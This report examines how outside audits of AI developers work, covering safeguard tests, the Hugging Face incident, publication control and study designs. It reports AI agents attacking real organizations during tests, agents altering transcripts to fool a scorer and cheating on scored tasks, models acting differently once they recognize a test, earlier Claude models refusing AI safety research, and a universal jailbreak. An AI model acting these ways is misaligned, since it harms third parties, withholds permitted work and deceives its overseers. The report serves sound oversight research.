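The UK AI Security Institute's tests provide some of the best evidence that developers fix weaknesses that outsiders find. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had been testing its safeguards against biological misuse since May, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and later those for GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others with changes to its enforcement or extra training for its filters.

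Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart early versions of the filters that protect Claude. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any forbidden request. Anthropic then restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

These fixes are easier to link to outsiders than OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face attack, because the testers reported specific weaknesses and the developers responded to them. However, the accounts come from the developers and don't show how many weaknesses the developers left open or the testers missed, any of which could be as serious as those that were fixed.

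In another case, the public cannot tell whether the institute's tests prompted a change. The institute had found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. METR initially objected that nobody had established the cause of the improvement, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately.

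### Outside tests that caused harm

Testing can itself cause an accident. Anthropic's models broke into three real organizations during tests that an outside firm had arranged. Anthropic then halted outside hacking tests, and so lost some of the evidence they provide.

OpenAI was running its own ExploitGym tests when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so moving the work in-house doesn't guarantee safety. In both cases the companies were trying to measure a dangerous ability, which usually means switching off some protections. A safety committee can ask who is responsible for keeping the model contained, whether anyone has tried to break the containment with a harmless exercise, and who can stop the test at any hour. The answers to all three questions should be in the auditor's contract before the auditor receives the model.

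In response to incidents like this, METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Ideally, independent researchers would do the investigations or at least review them. The Hugging Face investigation covered only part of this. Its agreed questions left out how the behavior had arisen in training and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

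### The developer's say over publication

In all of METR's reviews, the developer had some control over what METR could publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its gpt-oss review, and it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison with a confidential draft. Anthropic could block publication of METR's 2026 review of the company's research-automation claims, but it did not do so or remove anything.

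After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the investigators' public report. Their private version included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response.

Evaluators defend these terms as necessary for access, and they have won some protections. Anthropic let METR announce that a review was under way, so the public would have noticed if the result never appeared. In future reviews, METR wants developers to have the right to remove only sensitive material, without a general veto. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators marked where important material was missing.

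Wijk and colleagues admit they worried that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. Redaction rules cannot prevent an auditor from softening its own language. A board can prevent this only by ensuring that managers' feelings about the last report do not affect whether outsiders are invited again.

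### Models that recognize a test

An auditor's test is much less informative if a model behaves well only because it has recognized the test. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by generating new scenarios for each run. METR expected models to recognize those as artificial too, and asked for a deeper study of how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they had a scored task, and they behaved worse because of it. Some also tried to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be with customers. Auditors can compare test results with records of ordinary use inside the company, which is one reason to give them access to both.

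Cheating also makes it hard to score a model's abilities. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure was also beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A board that received only one of these figures could misjudge the model's abilities.

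Tests and reviews of AI models go out of date quickly. Anthropic had to rely on its employee survey because Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the relevant tests. By the time METR finished its two-month review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the risk report nor the review covered. An auditor can finish the next review sooner by reusing the parts that change slowly, such as its check of how the company runs surveys, but it has to reach a new conclusion about each model.

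### How strong is this evidence?

These cases show that outsiders with good access can find things that a company's staff missed or did not publish. They are much weaker evidence that audits work in general, because developers chose to take part in every case and could set many of the terms. Companies that open their records voluntarily may be more careful than those that don't, and reviews that ended badly may never have become public.

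The reviews also lack a comparison group. OpenAI would surely have made repairs after attacking another company even without METR's visit, but nobody knows how many of the same repairs it would have chosen. None of the reviews measured whether accidents became rarer afterwards, whereas the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did measure pollution.

Comparing whole companies would not settle whether audits reduce serious incidents. Suppose three audited developers had a total of 6 serious incidents in a year and three unaudited ones had a total of 12. If audits had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one year in four. Audited companies might also report more incidents only because someone was looking for them.

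A better study would work inside one company and count smaller events. For example, a developer that trains agents in 40 separate environments could choose 20 at random to audit in January and leave the other 20 until July, since auditors can't visit them all at once anyway. The same automatic monitor would count how often agents in all 40 tried to get around a restriction. If attempts fell in the first group but not in the second, the audit would be the likely reason. OpenAI has already counted this kind of behavior across part of a training run, so the measurement is feasible, though researchers would have to make sure that agents weren't just learning to avoid the monitor.

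The study should also measure how many faults auditors miss. Staff who are not involved in the audit could plant 40 harmless faults, such as a disabled log or a missing approval, and count how many the auditors find. The auditors should know that some faults have been planted, but not where. If they found 24, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Even this rough result would help a board decide whether to pay for an audit, because the audit in the earlier worked example broke even if it found at least 41% of serious defects. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

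Finally, the company would have to record every serious finding before its outcome was known, then add what the board did about it and how long the repair took. An outside researcher should keep the list so that the company could not later remove cases that reflect badly on it. After 20 or 30 findings, directors would have a rough estimate of how often they act on an auditor's warning, which none of the five cases provides.
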